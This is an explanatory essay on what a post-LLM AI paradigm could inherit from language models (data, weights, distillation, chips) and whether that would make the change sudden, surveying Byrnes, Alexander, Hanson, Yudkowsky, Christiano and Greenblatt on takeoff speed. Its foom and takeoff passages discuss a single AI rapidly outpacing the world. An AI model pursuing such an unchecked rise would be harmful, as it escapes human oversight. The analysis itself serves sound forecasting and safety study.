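# What a new AI paradigm could inherit from large language models, and whether that would make the change sudden

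## What a successor could take over, and what counts as a jump

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are the dominant kind of AI in 2026, but they may not remain so. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) lists technological paradigm shifts as one of four pathways from human-level AI to superintelligence. The other three are larger models and more data, better coordination among AI agents, and AI that improves itself. A paradigm here is a basic way of building AI: its architecture (how the network is laid out), its training objective (what training pushes it to get right) and what it learns from. Language models are the incumbent, and any paradigm that overtakes them is the successor, whoever builds it.

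Suppose a laboratory finds a better learning method next year. There will already be many trained language models, data centres built to run them, and engineers who have spent years making them work. How much of this could the new method use, and would using it make the change smoother or more abrupt?

Some companies are already looking for such a method. Ineffable Intelligence, a London start-up led by the former Google DeepMind researcher David Silver, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. Silver wants to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things out and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, calls the company an "anti-LLM" developer (short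 for large language model). But Google Cloud will supply it with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*. The company rejects the way language models learn, but it is still starting with rented space in the AI industry's existing data centres.

### How the incumbent works

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they split a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes the tokens so far as input and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Developers then adjust the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The network is a Transformer, a design from 2017 whose characteristic part is attention. At each token, the network compares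 that token with every earlier one and blends in information from those that match best.

The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks that a program can score, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. A task together with its automatic scoring is called a reinforcement learning environment.

Nobody has shown that pretraining followed by fine-tuning must stop yielding progress. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report from Google DeepMind, gives some theoretical reasons to think that this approach could go very far, but calls them "neither complete nor conclusive". It also lists continual learning, handling very long texts, and robust planning as practical weaknesses of today's models. A successor might come from an attempt to fix one of these weaknesses, or from unrelated work.

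### The assets

Seven things could pass from the incumbent to a successor.

- Human text and other data: books, web pages, code, images and video, together with the work of cleaning and selecting them. In an essay for the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group, the author suggests that much of the recent gain in training efficiency came from better data and not from better algorithms. If so, a good part of what looks like progress in language models is progress in training material, and a different network could learn from it too.
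- Model outputs: the text, code and worked solutions that language models write, and the probabilities behind each token. Training data that a model has written or rewritten goes by the name of synthetic data.
- Weights.
- Reinforcement learning environments. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, environments included, by the same essay's account.
- Chips and the buildings that house, power and cool them.
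- Software for training a network across thousands of chips, for running it cheaply and for testing it.
- AI systems that do engineering. Subramani (2026), in *Who Builds the Next Model?*, describes AI as having started to help build the next AI. How much this matters is in dispute. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects language models to help in finding a new paradigm only in the way that search engines and programming libraries help.

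### Copying behaviour and copying weights

A successor can inherit from a trained model in two ways. Weight transfer starts the new model from the old one's trained parameters instead of from random numbers, so the new network must have places to put those parameters. Distillation trains the new model (the student) to reproduce the outputs or output probabilities of the old one (the teacher). It works regardless of the structural difference between the two networks, as *Knowledge Distillation and Student-Teacher Learning for Visual Intelligence* (2020) notes.

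*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) treats a network's knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs, which a second network can learn. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean thought that researchers had neglected this possibility because they equated knowledge with parameter values, which made it hard to see how a network could change its form and keep what it knows. In one test, a large network trained on handwritten digits made 67 errors. A smaller one made 146 when it trained alone, and 74 when it also had to match the large network's probabilities. They then removed every 3 from the material used for distillation. After they corrected one of its parameters, the smaller network still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, though it had seen none in training. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the large network gave to other digits.

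For language models, the usual objective adds up the disagreement between teacher and student over all the tokens of a text. Raje, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Attention Linearization*, write it in this form:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_T(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big),\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_T\|p_\theta)=\sum_y p_T(y)\log\frac{p_T(y)}{p_\theta(y)}$$

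Here $x$ is a text from the collection $\mathcal{D}$, $x_{<t}$ is the part before position $t$, and $y$ runs over every token that could come next. The teacher's probability is $p_T$, and the student's is $p_\theta$, which depends on the student's weights $\theta$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

Take a language with only three words, and the sentence "She parked the …". The teacher gives *car* 0.70, *truck* 0.25 and *carrot* 0.05. Student A gives 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. Student B gives 0.70, 0.10 and 0.20, and so rates a parked carrot above a parked truck. With natural logarithms, A's divergence from the teacher is

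$$0.70\ln\tfrac{0.70}{0.70}+0.25\ln\tfrac{0.25}{0.20}+0.05\ln\tfrac{0.05}{0.10}\approx 0+0.056-0.035=0.021$$

and the same sum for B comes to 0.160. Distillation therefore penalises B more than seven times as heavily.

Plain training on the teacher's text would miss this. If the teacher happened to write "She parked the car", the loss would be 0.357 for both students, because it is the negative logarithm of the probability that each gave to *car*. Over many sentences, *truck* would turn up a quarter of the time, and B would eventually learn the right proportions. The teacher's probabilities give the student these proportions with every example, which is why Hinton and colleagues could often train a student on much less data. But anyone who can use a chatbot can save what it writes, while getting the full probabilities is harder and normally requires the weights or the owner's cooperation.

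The teacher can correct either fixed text (off-policy distillation) or text that the student has just written (on-policy distillation). On-policy distillation takes more compute, but it trains the student to recover from its own mistakes.

### Three distances

How many of the assets a successor could use depends on how far it stands from a language model.

The kind of successor closest to current large language models has a new architecture but the same objective, predicting the next token. For example, Raje and colleagues replaced 27 of the 36 attention layers in a trained Transformer with linear attention, a mechanism that needs less computation and keeps a fixed-size summary of earlier tokens instead of a record of each one. They copied nearly everything else and then distilled the original into the new model, using both weight transfer and distillation. The result is a hybrid model, meaning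 one that combines parts of the incumbent architecture with parts of another.

A second possibility is a successor that keeps a similar network but generates text differently. Diffusion language models start from a blanked-out or scrambled passage and fill in many tokens over several rounds, whereas today's chatbots write from left to right. Training such a model can still start from the old model's weights. The old model's next-token probabilities are harder to reuse, because the new model has to predict tokens throughout the passage at each step, not just the next one.

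The successor farthest from today's language models would be a different kind of learner. Byrnes has in mind an algorithm like the one in the human brain, which would not imitate text at all. He compares it to AlphaZero, which reached superhuman play without any human games to copy. A language model's weights could not be transferred to the new system, because it would have nowhere to put them. Some developers working on such learners do not want language models' outputs either. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, and they call synthetic data "a big mistake" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

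That is the founders' view of their own bet, but a technical concern gives it some support. *From AGI to ASI* points out that watching someone else act is not always enough to learn how to make decisions. For example, a log of a good driver's turns does not show what the driver had seen, or what a different turn would have led to. The report also notes that AI systems can pool the raw corrections to their weights when they are copies of one design. A successor of another design could not use those corrections.

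A much better AI might not have to differ so much from language models. In replies to *Foom & Doom 1*, one reader argues that a new paradigm could build on language models even if they are not enough on their own, and another expects human-level AI to look like "some extra stuff stapled to an LLM". Byrnes disagrees, and for now both sides rely more on intuitions about the brain than on evidence.

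World models are hard to place on the scale. *Top developers are pivoting from chatbots to physical AI* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li as saying that language models learn the statistical structure of text, while world models learn that of space and time. Yann LeCun, who left Meta to found a company in this field, wants an agent that can predict the consequences of its own actions. Text is less useful to such a system, but it could use the chips and much of the training software unchanged.

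The table gives a rough guide to what could carry over in principle.

| Asset | New architecture, same objective | New way of generating | Different learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text and other data | As it is | As it is | As something to read, not to imitate |
| Model outputs | Text and probabilities | Mainly text | Perhaps as answers from a tutor |
| Weights | Many | Most | None |
| Reinforcement learning environments | As they are | With some adapting | Possibly the most useful data of all |
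| Chips and buildings | Yes, if the new computation suits the chips | Yes | Yes, possibly far more than it needs |
| Software | Most | Most | Some |
| AI systems that do engineering | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Catch-up time and the size of the jump

People may call a change of paradigm "sudden" because the catch-up time is short or because the jump is large. Catch-up time is how long a successor takes to go from a prototype to the incumbent's level. The size of the jump is how far the best available AI rises above its earlier trend when the successor arrives.

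Measuring a jump requires a scale that covers both old and new systems. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) built one by statistically combining many tests, which makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. On Epoch AI's index of this kind, the top score has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The change roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. This was a change in the rate of progress, whereas a jump would be a new system scoring well above what the existing trend predicted.

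Another common measure is effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. If a new method reaches the same ability with a tenth of the computation, a training run of $10^{25}$ operations counts as one of $10^{26}$, an order of magnitude more. The Epoch AI essay estimates the improvement from software at about tenfold a year, with a range from 2 to 50.

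This yardstick is harder to apply between paradigms, because the ratio can change with scale. In experiments that the essay discusses, a modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older kind of language network, at $10^{15}$ operations, and 26 times as efficient at $3\times10^{16}$. Extending the curve to $10^{23}$ gives a factor above 20,000, though that is five orders of magnitude beyond the largest runs in the study. So a prototype can look only modestly better at small scale and still be far more efficient at large scale. If no amount of computation would bring the old method to the new method's level, the ratio has no finite value.

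A separate problem, and the most important one here, is that distillation reduces the computation needed to reach a known level of ability but gives no access to a higher one. DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's language model BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities and took 3% as much computation to train, not counting the computation already used to train BERT. Both are Transformers, but suppose DistilBERT had been the first product of a new paradigm and BERT the best model in the world. The new paradigm would have nearly caught up with about a thirtieth of the computation, but BERT would still have been the best available AI. Reuse would have sharply shortened the time needed to catch up, but any jump would have had to come from what the new method could learn after it had learned all it could from its teacher.

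Catching up can be very quick even without a change of paradigm. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds that the computation needed to match a given level of ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year between 2023 and 2025. This rate does not measure how fast the frontier advances.

Takeoff is a separate concept, meaning the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. A successor might arrive before takeoff, during it, or never. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander (2026) expects a successor to catch up quickly without causing a jump. He argues that most of the five years between the Transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, which the industry has already done, so a new paradigm would most likely start wherever language models stall and continue at the same rate. Byrnes expects his brain-like learner to go from seeming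 irrelevance to superintelligence in two years at most, which would be an enormous jump by a system that inherited almost nothing from language models.

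## Arguments that reuse makes the change abrupt or smooth

The disagreement between Byrnes and Alexander has an older version. In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a series of blog posts about whether a single AI could improve so fast that it left the rest of the world behind. The posts later appeared as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Part of the argument was about whether AIs of different designs could share what they had learned. The same problem arises in transferring a language model's knowledge to a successor.

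### Sharing knowledge between designs

Yudkowsky thought that they mostly could not. His argument runs:

1. An AI stores what it has learned in its own internal terms. Even two copies of one program that both see an apple for the first time will form separate concepts of it, and someone has to work out which concept in one matches which in the other.
2. This is harder still between AIs of different designs.
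3. Raw data is easy to share, and the cheaper computing becomes, the easier it is for each AI to do its own learning from that data.
4. Therefore AIs will mostly learn for themselves, and an AI that finds a way to improve itself will keep most of the benefit.

His evidence was the state of the field in 2008, when someone writing a chess program could get a database of stored games but could not buy ready-made chess knowledge and add it to the program. He made exceptions for AIs that share a design and were built to trade knowledge, and for major insights, such as a new general-purpose algorithm, which might be worth selling.

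In his reply "Shared AI Wins", Hanson attributed this to the field being young. New technologies begin in many incompatible styles, as cars did when some ran on steam, and then settle on one. After that, firms compete over small variations and can use one another's improvements, while those who stick with an odd standard tend to lose. He also thought AI would need a vast amount of content, by which he meant anything in a system that helps it focus attention well, including more than facts. Groups that accumulate content together would usually beat a loner who starts from scratch, and no single project would get far ahead.

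For Hanson, the remaining question was how powerful architecture is and how quickly people can find new architectural ideas. Twenty ideas that each doubled a system's effectiveness would together multiply it by about a million ($2^{20}$). He thought one project would need far more than that to take over the world.

People who have revisited these predictions still disagree about who did better. Hanson can point out that most of the field converged on neural networks and then on the Transformer, that developers routinely connect image-trained networks to language models, and that many programs have used BERT's internal representations as a starting point. Yudkowsky can point out that companies mostly train new large language models from scratch. Averaging the weights of two networks can combine their abilities, but usually only if both began from the same weights and shared their early training.

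Hanson was right that AI needed a huge inheritance of human content but wrong about the form it would take. He called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and the right architecture. A Transformer trained on raw text is fairly close to that combination, although the text is itself the human inheritance he had in mind.

Sharing became easy because designs grew alike, but that convergence is less reassuring for a change of paradigm. A successor departs from the common design, so the old weights are hardest to use when it arrives. Distillation still avoids Yudkowsky's obstacle, because it copies answers rather than internal concepts.

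Yudkowsky's premises also don't establish that the rise would be fast. An AI that cannot inherit anyone's knowledge has to learn everything itself, which should slow it down unless computing is very cheap. Byrnes's argument relies mostly on cheap computing.

### Little knowledge, plenty of chips

Byrnes expects the successor to inherit hardly any knowledge from language models, and far more computing power than it needs. His premises are these:

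1. The human brain shows that a much better learning algorithm exists. It must be fairly simple, because it fits in the genome and because little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees.
2. Without imitation of text, an AI would have to work its own way up to human-level understanding, and anything that could keep it from superintelligence would also have kept it from getting that far.
3. It needs very little computation. Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level AI from scratch, with a thousandth of the computation that went into large language models in 2022. Going by his figure for GPT-4, that is about $2\times10^{22}$ operations.

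He concludes that once the method does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take between 0 and 30 more person-years of research. The forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, which is based on language models, puts the same gap at millions of person-years. His upper limit in calendar time is two years. At the low end, a single training run would produce the first impressive results and then superintelligence, perhaps within a week. None of this requires the AI to improve itself, though he thinks it might.

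If training takes so little compute, a successor does not need the language-model industry's data centres to catch up. But those data centres would let hundreds of millions of copies of it run almost immediately, so reusing the hardware would multiply the effects of a jump that had already happened. Byrnes also notes that the builders of GPT-4 had to build huge data centres and train many experts, and that the next paradigm will not have to wait for either.

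The premise about computation is the weakest. Byrnes says he will not defend it in the essay, and he bases it on his opinions about what the brain computes. He cites the gap between LSTMs and Transformers, but that gap does not show that a change of method could make it possible to train a human-level AI on a gaming graphics card.

His two years also leave out most of the time the new method spends catching up with language models. They begin when the method first does something that people recognise as a step towards human-level AI, and language models have set a high standard for that. Hardly anyone will pay for or take an interest in a method that does less than a chatbot already can. So the method may spend many years as a niche research subject, then go from meeting that standard to superintelligence in very little time. Language models thus make the change look more sudden even if the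 new method takes nothing from them.

Critics say that developers could use the easy ways of strengthening an AI, such as more speed, greater size and more copies, before it reaches human level, to make up for a weak algorithm. Those gains would then no longer be available to produce a sudden jump. Byrnes replies that he cannot think of a bottleneck that would keep progress smooth. It would have to let the method do impressive things, yet keep it short of superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of experiments.

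This is a reasonable challenge, but nobody has found the algorithm yet, so being unable to name its bottleneck is weak evidence that it has none. One reader of the essay suggested that the brain might depend on perhaps twenty separate innovations. Evolution works in small steps, so each must have been useful when it appeared, and a developer who had found only some of them might get an AI that was very expensive to run or about as capable as an unskilled worker. Another reader objected that although inventors improved the steam engine step by step, someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in. That objection is a good one if developers copy the brain, but it is less convincing if they improve a learning method by trial and error.

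In reply to the argument about twenty innovations, Byrnes said that a system with only some of them would not count as impressive, because it would do nothing that language models cannot. His forecast covers only the period from "impressive" to superintelligence, and he grants that reaching "impressive" could take long, hard work. He also expects the new paradigm to benefit from 100,000 existing neuroscience papers, which would become useful once people understood the brain's algorithm in outline.

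### The same chips and the opposite conclusion

Alexander also argues that, because the chips will already exist, the scaling up that delayed ChatGPT need not happen again. If someone invents a new paradigm in 2030, he says, any leading laboratory that believes in it can quickly supply enough computation to train models the size of a human brain. He expects nobody to risk much on a replacement while more computation still improves language models. If those improvements stop, he expects a few months of confusion while the laboratories try proposals they already have, after which progress resumes from the same point and at the same rate.

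Alexander and Byrnes agree that the next change of paradigm will skip the slowest part of the last one, because the computing power already exists. Byrnes thinks this could allow a sudden leap, while Alexander thinks it means there will be no long pause. Their conclusions differ because they disagree about how much computation the new method will need. If it needs about as much as a language model, existing data centres will let it catch up with language models, but if it needs a thousandth as much, they will have far more computing power than it requires.

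Having the compute ready does not by itself show that progress would continue at "the same rate", as Alexander claims, or even that the new method would start where language models stopped. Suppose that language models stall at $10^{27}$ operations, and that a rival method is ten times as efficient at that scale. A laboratory that trains the rival with $10^{27}$ operations will get a system equivalent to a language model trained with $10^{28}$, ten times the compute at which language models stalled. The successor would start at the level language models had reached only if the two methods were about equally efficient at the time of the switch.

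The change would be smooth if laboratories kept testing rival methods at large scale and switched as soon as one matched language models. But Alexander expects them not to scale up the rivals until language models stall. The longer a good method goes without a large-scale run, the bigger the jump when somebody finally does one. His conclusion that the change will be smooth could still hold, because new methods usually work badly at first, so the first large run would fall well short of what the method can eventually do.

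A smaller problem with his history is that some of the delay was spent learning how to use the Transformer. His own list of landmark discoveries leading to modern language models includes the use of human feedback to turn a text predictor into a chatbot, in 2022, and the step to reasoning models, in 2024. A successor close to today's models could borrow these techniques, but a very different learner might need its own.

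For the date of the next paradigm, Alexander uses Lindy's law. This rule of thumb gives something that has lasted $T$ years an even chance of lasting $T$ more. In its usual form, the chance that it ends within the next $t$ years is

$$P(t)=\frac{t}{T+t}$$

Language models were nine years old when he wrote in May 2026. The formula gives a 50% chance of an equally large advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three, since $3/(9+3)=0.25$. For an advance as large as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, it gives a 25% chance within about five years. He treats these waits as upper limits because the number of researchers has grown so much. In 2025, Byrnes estimated that the next paradigm was "probably 5 to 25 years" away. Both estimates are compatible with either an abrupt or a smooth change.

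### Poor versions first

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) also relies on the idea that new methods work badly at first. Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will build a slightly worse version of human-level AI first, and that version will already transform the economy and military power. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes his test, which counts takeoff as gradual if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year ($2^{1/4}\approx1.19$), so people would have several extraordinary years as a warning. Christiano expected a gradual takeoff but gave a fast one about one chance in three.

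Byrnes rejects the forecast and expects superintelligence to arrive in a world much like the present one. His point about the standard that language models have set is also an answer to Christiano. A slightly worse version of a technology is a valuable product when nothing comparable exists, but a slightly worse version of a successor to language models has to compete with them and may earn nothing until it outperforms them.

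In a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt responds to this argument that reuse would make the change smoother. Developers could combine an early, weak version of the new paradigm with language models. It would then be enough for the new paradigm to add something to language models without beating them, and its improvement would show up as part of the existing trend. Greenblatt also expects computing power to drive progress, so that each ability first appears in a system that is expensive to train. He therefore concludes that, more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone will use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research.

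Greenblatt also identifies the algorithm's efficiency as a bottleneck. To match top human experts, an early version might need a thousand times the computation that a human brain uses in a lifetime. Reducing this to the brain's level would take a lot of research.

From AlphaZero's training in the board game Go, he estimates that going from a skilled human level (two standard deviations above the median player) to a strongly superhuman one (7.5 above) takes 30 to 300 times as much computation. For AI in general, he expects slower returns of about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in computation around the level of the best humans. At that rate, the same gain of 5.5 standard deviations would take nearly 40,000 times as much computation.

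The time needed to scale up by these factors depends on how fast computation can grow. Greenblatt equates two years of overall AI progress with a roughly 400-fold rise in effective compute, or twentyfold a year. At that pace, a factor of 30 to 300 takes between 1.1 and 1.9 years, which is within Byrnes's upper limit of two, and a factor of 40,000 takes about three and a half. But if a successor first worked on a small cluster, its developers could move it to a large data centre and get the whole factor of 300 at once, without waiting for the industry to grow. Greenblatt concedes this in part, saying that scaling could be fast if the big data centres are "still just lying around". His smooth path therefore depends on the first useful version already needing most of the available computing power.

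Another of his comments on the essay gives probabilities:

- About 3% that a small team with less computing power than 32 of Nvidia's H100 chips takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks. This assumes that no larger group has built powerful AI first, and that other groups are not deliberately holding back.
- About 10% that a sudden paradigm shift or burst of better algorithms causes a huge jump before AI can fully automate AI research. He counts a jump as huge if it equals at least two years of overall progress, the 400-fold rise in effective compute.
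- About 20% that such a jump happens at any time before AI far beyond human level.

He warns that the 3% is not a very stable judgement, and that the 400-fold measure may mean little if current methods have limits that no amount of computation can overcome. He also thinks that greater computing power and the automation of research by AI, both of which a successor would inherit, make a huge jump more plausible. So the most detailed case for a smooth change still allows that some kinds of reuse make an abrupt one more likely.

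His view does not depend on language models reaching human level by themselves. He gives about a 65% chance that language models will be the main paradigm if human-level AI comes before 2035. He counts the money already going into AI as some evidence for gradual change, because the gradual view predicts massive investment before the decisive systems and the "brain in a basement" view does not. But he estimates that this evidence favours the gradual view by only about two to one, so someone who began at ten to one for the basement view would still favour it at five to one.

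### Starting from a language model

Combining a new method with language models smooths the change only if the combination works. Byrnes thinks imitation would interfere. When a person hears a remark she doesn't understand, she notices and asks what it means. A language model that meets the remark in training becomes more likely to write it in the same context. Byrnes expects that building this kind of imitation into a brain-like learner would hinder its understanding, and that any mixture of such a learner and a language model would be no better than a language model. He does think it helps to *predict* what other people will say, which a learner can do without saying it too.

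One participant in the same discussion points out in reply that language models trained on miscellaneous code become better at many other tasks, so imitation can teach more than repetition. The participant adds that developers would need only some way to get value out of the data, which could be one that brains do not use, and would not have to install a reflex.

Byrnes compares language models to the Go programs before AlphaGo, which played decently until a different method overtook them. If the comparison holds, according to the same reply, language models would do a large share of human work before their successor arrived, and the successor would then need a year or two and vast computing power to beat the best humans. This would be much less sudden than the "brain in a basement" scenario.

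Reinforcement learning researchers have a similar dispute, and some of them are already building such systems. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that human data is running out as a source of progress in mathematics, programming and science. They say that it does not contain new theorems or inventions, and that any fixed procedure for producing synthetic data will soon fall behind an agent that keeps improving. They conclude that agents must generate their own data by acting and observing the results, and that this data will eventually dwarf human data.

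They also see a danger in inheriting human ways of thinking. An agent that imitated the best thinkers of 300 years ago would have reasoned about physics in Newton's terms, and it could have got further only by testing its predictions against the world. Without such tests, they write, an agent becomes "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

None of this rules out starting from human data, as Silver and Sutton's own leading example did. AlphaProof, a system for proving theorems, began with around a hundred thousand formal proofs written by mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more through reinforcement learning. Silver and Sutton also consider today's technology a sufficient foundation for what they want, given the right algorithms.

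Sutton took a harder line later, in *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview from September 2025. Dwarkesh Patel asked him why a system that learns from experience could not begin with a language model. Patel argued that imitation gives a model reasonable first guesses, so it gets some answers right and reinforcement learning has something to reward.

Knowledge learned from human text can make an otherwise unlearnable task learnable. Suppose a problem takes twenty steps, with ten options at each, one of them correct, and only a complete solution earns a reward. A learner that guesses at random succeeds about once in $10^{20}$ attempts, so it has almost no chance of ever earning a reward to learn from. A learner that has picked up enough from human text to choose correctly 70% of the time succeeds with probability $0.7^{20}\approx0.0008$, or about once in 1,250 attempts, which is enough to learn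 from. This head start matters less in tasks that give rewards along the way, as many tasks in the physical world do.

One of Sutton's two objections was that a language model's knowledge is not prior knowledge. A prior belief is a first guess at some truth that later experience can check, and in his view a language model has no goal, so nothing defines the right thing to say. Patel replied that models had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where solving the problem correctly is a goal. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case, closer to computation and planning, whereas an agent has to learn the consequences of its actions in the physical world.

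This objection is strong against a model that has only learned to predict text, but weaker against one that then goes through reinforcement learning, because the reward defines what is right and can correct the model's guesses. Those guesses can be useful even if nothing in the first stage of training marked them as true or false.

Sutton's other objection was historical. He agreed that starting from human knowledge does not have to be bad, but said that in practice "it has always turned out to be bad". In his account, people become attached to the approach based on human knowledge and then lose to those who use methods that improve with more computation, though he called the psychological part speculation. AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed its predecessors at Go without training on human games, is the kind of case he has in mind, while AlphaProof counts against "always". If the trouble lies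 in researchers' habits, a laboratory could avoid it by using a language model for the first stage of training and then relying on experience.

Silver's reason for doing without human knowledge is partly scientific. In a talk reported by Physics World, he said that supplying such knowledge does not answer the deepest question for AI, which is how a system can learn to solve problems for itself. A company might agree and still use human knowledge because it is quicker.

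Patel returned to the subject in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*. He accepted much of Sutton's criticism, including that language models cannot learn continually, but still held that imitation complements reinforcement learning. He compared human data to fossil fuels, which are finite but were not a dead end for civilisation. He expects language models to reach human-level AI first and then build successors that follow Sutton's vision. If so, the most important thing language models contributed to their successors would be the work of building them.

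If Patel is right that a successor would start from a language model, it begins near that model's level, and people can watch it improve from there. If Sutton is right, it starts from scratch, attracts little notice while it is worse than a chatbot, and may still be improving quickly when it overtakes one. Sutton's path takes longer but ends more abruptly. Patel's path could also be abrupt, because it skips the slow early stage. If learning from experience is very fast after that, the rise above human level could begin within weeks of the first serious attempt.

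### The facts in dispute

These writers differ less in their logic than in their guesses about a handful of facts:

- How much computation the first useful version needs, compared with what the industry already has. If that version fills the largest data centres, further scaling has to wait for new chips. If it fits on a few dozen chips, its developers can scale it up a thousandfold as soon as they can free the machines.
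- Whether an incomplete version of the new method is worth using, either alone or attached to a language model. A useful one would bring in money and attention early. Otherwise the work stays obscure until it is nearly finished.
- How much of a language model's knowledge a different learner can absorb, and whether the knowledge later holds it back. Experiments can already measure this for designs close to the Transformer. For a brain-like learner, nobody has anything to experiment on.
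- Whether laboratories try rival methods at large scale while language models are still improving. Regular trials would reveal a better method when its advantage was small.
- How much of the delay between an invention and its success goes into building computing power, and how much into working out how to use the invention. A successor can skip the building, but it inherits the know-how only if the old techniques still apply.

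## Head start, speed and size of the jump in simple models

Some of these disputed facts affect when a successor would overtake language models, while others affect how fast or how far AI would improve afterwards. A model made of two straight lines helps separate these effects. It is only an illustration, because its inputs are round numbers that nobody has measured for a real successor.

### Two straight lines

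Measure both paradigms in effective compute and count in orders of magnitude, so that each step is a factor of ten. The incumbent gains $g$ steps a year. When a prototype of the successor first works, it stands $d$ steps behind, and from then on it gains $s$ steps a year. The gap shrinks by $s-g$ each year, so the successor draws level after

$$t=\frac{d}{s-g}\ \text{years}$$

If the existing paradigm improves twentyfold a year ($g=1.3$), the pace behind Greenblatt's 400-fold threshold, a prototype that is 10,000 times behind ($d=4$) and improves a thousandfold a year ($s=3$) catches up in $4/1.7\approx2.35$ years.

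Knowledge taken from language models, as weights or outputs, reduces $d$. Existing data centres raise $s$, because nobody has to wait for new ones to be built.

| Case | $d$ | $s$ | Years to catch up | Growth of the best AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inheritance | 4 | 3 | 2.35 | A thousandfold a year |
| Inherited knowledge | 0.5 | 3 | 0.29 | A thousandfold a year |
| Inherited compute | 4 | 12 | 0.37 | Tenfold a month |
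| Both | 0.5 | 12 | 0.05 | Tenfold a month |

Inherited knowledge and inherited compute each bring the crossing forward by about two years here, but only inherited compute also makes it steeper. With inherited knowledge alone, progress in the best available AI still speeds up from twentyfold to a thousandfold a year, just as it would have two years later without the inheritance.

The successor's line cannot stay this steep for long, because once its training runs are as large as the incumbent's, it has no more spare machines to use. Both paradigms then grow at the pace of the industry, and the lead settles at the successor's advantage in efficiency. If the successor gets as much from one operation as a language model gets from 100, the lead is two orders of magnitude, or about 1.5 years of progress at $g=1.3$. This lead is the size of the jump, and it is the same whether the successor started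 four steps behind or half a step. Ready compute changes how long the jump takes. The successor goes from level with the incumbent to 100-fold ahead in 14 months with $s=3$, and in about ten weeks with $s=12$.

In effect, Alexander predicts that this advantage will be close to zero when the switch happens, and Byrnes predicts that it will be enormous. If Sutton is right that inherited human knowledge holds a learner back, copying from language models would reduce both $d$ and the final advantage, so the successor would arrive sooner and the jump would be smaller.

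The value of $g$ is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth of training compute at fivefold a year. Combined with the Epoch AI essay's estimate of a tenfold yearly gain from software, this gives $g=1.7$, and the essay's range for software gives values from 1.0 to 2.4. Across that range, the wait would be between 2 and 6.7 years with $s=3$ and $d=4$. With $s=12$, it would be between 4.4 and 5 months, so a successor with plenty of chips would catch up quickly on any of these estimates.

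### From a small run to a large one

Ordinary data centres make a value as high as 12 possible for $s$. Suppose a prototype takes $10^{22}$ operations to train, roughly what Byrnes expects a human-level AI to need, and its developers want to try $10^{26}$. That is a large run by current standards. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than that. The biggest run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, took about $5\times10^{26}$.

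If the developers had to wait for computing power to grow fourfold a year, the ten-thousandfold increase would take $\log 10^4/\log 4\approx6.6$ years. But 100,000 existing chips, each delivering $4\times10^{14}$ useful operations a second, would finish the large run in

$$\frac{10^{26}}{10^5\times4\times10^{14}}=2.5\times10^6\ \text{seconds}\approx29\ \text{days}$$

Ten of the same chips could do the small run in the same 29 days. The largest data centre known to Epoch AI has the capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and at this rate per chip it could do the large run in less than two days. About 10,600 chips could do the large run in nine months, and Epoch AI thinks that longer training runs aren't worthwhile.

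In the two-line model, $s=12$ means covering four orders of magnitude in four months. That allows 29 days for the run and three months for everything else. Three months may be too little, because large runs can fail and developers usually try several intermediate sizes before they commit a whole data centre to one run.

Some training steps also have to happen in sequence. Each adjustment to a network's weights starts from the result of the last, and an agent that learns by acting has to wait to see what its action did. If training took a million successive updates of at least ten seconds each, it would last at least about 116 days, however many chips were used.

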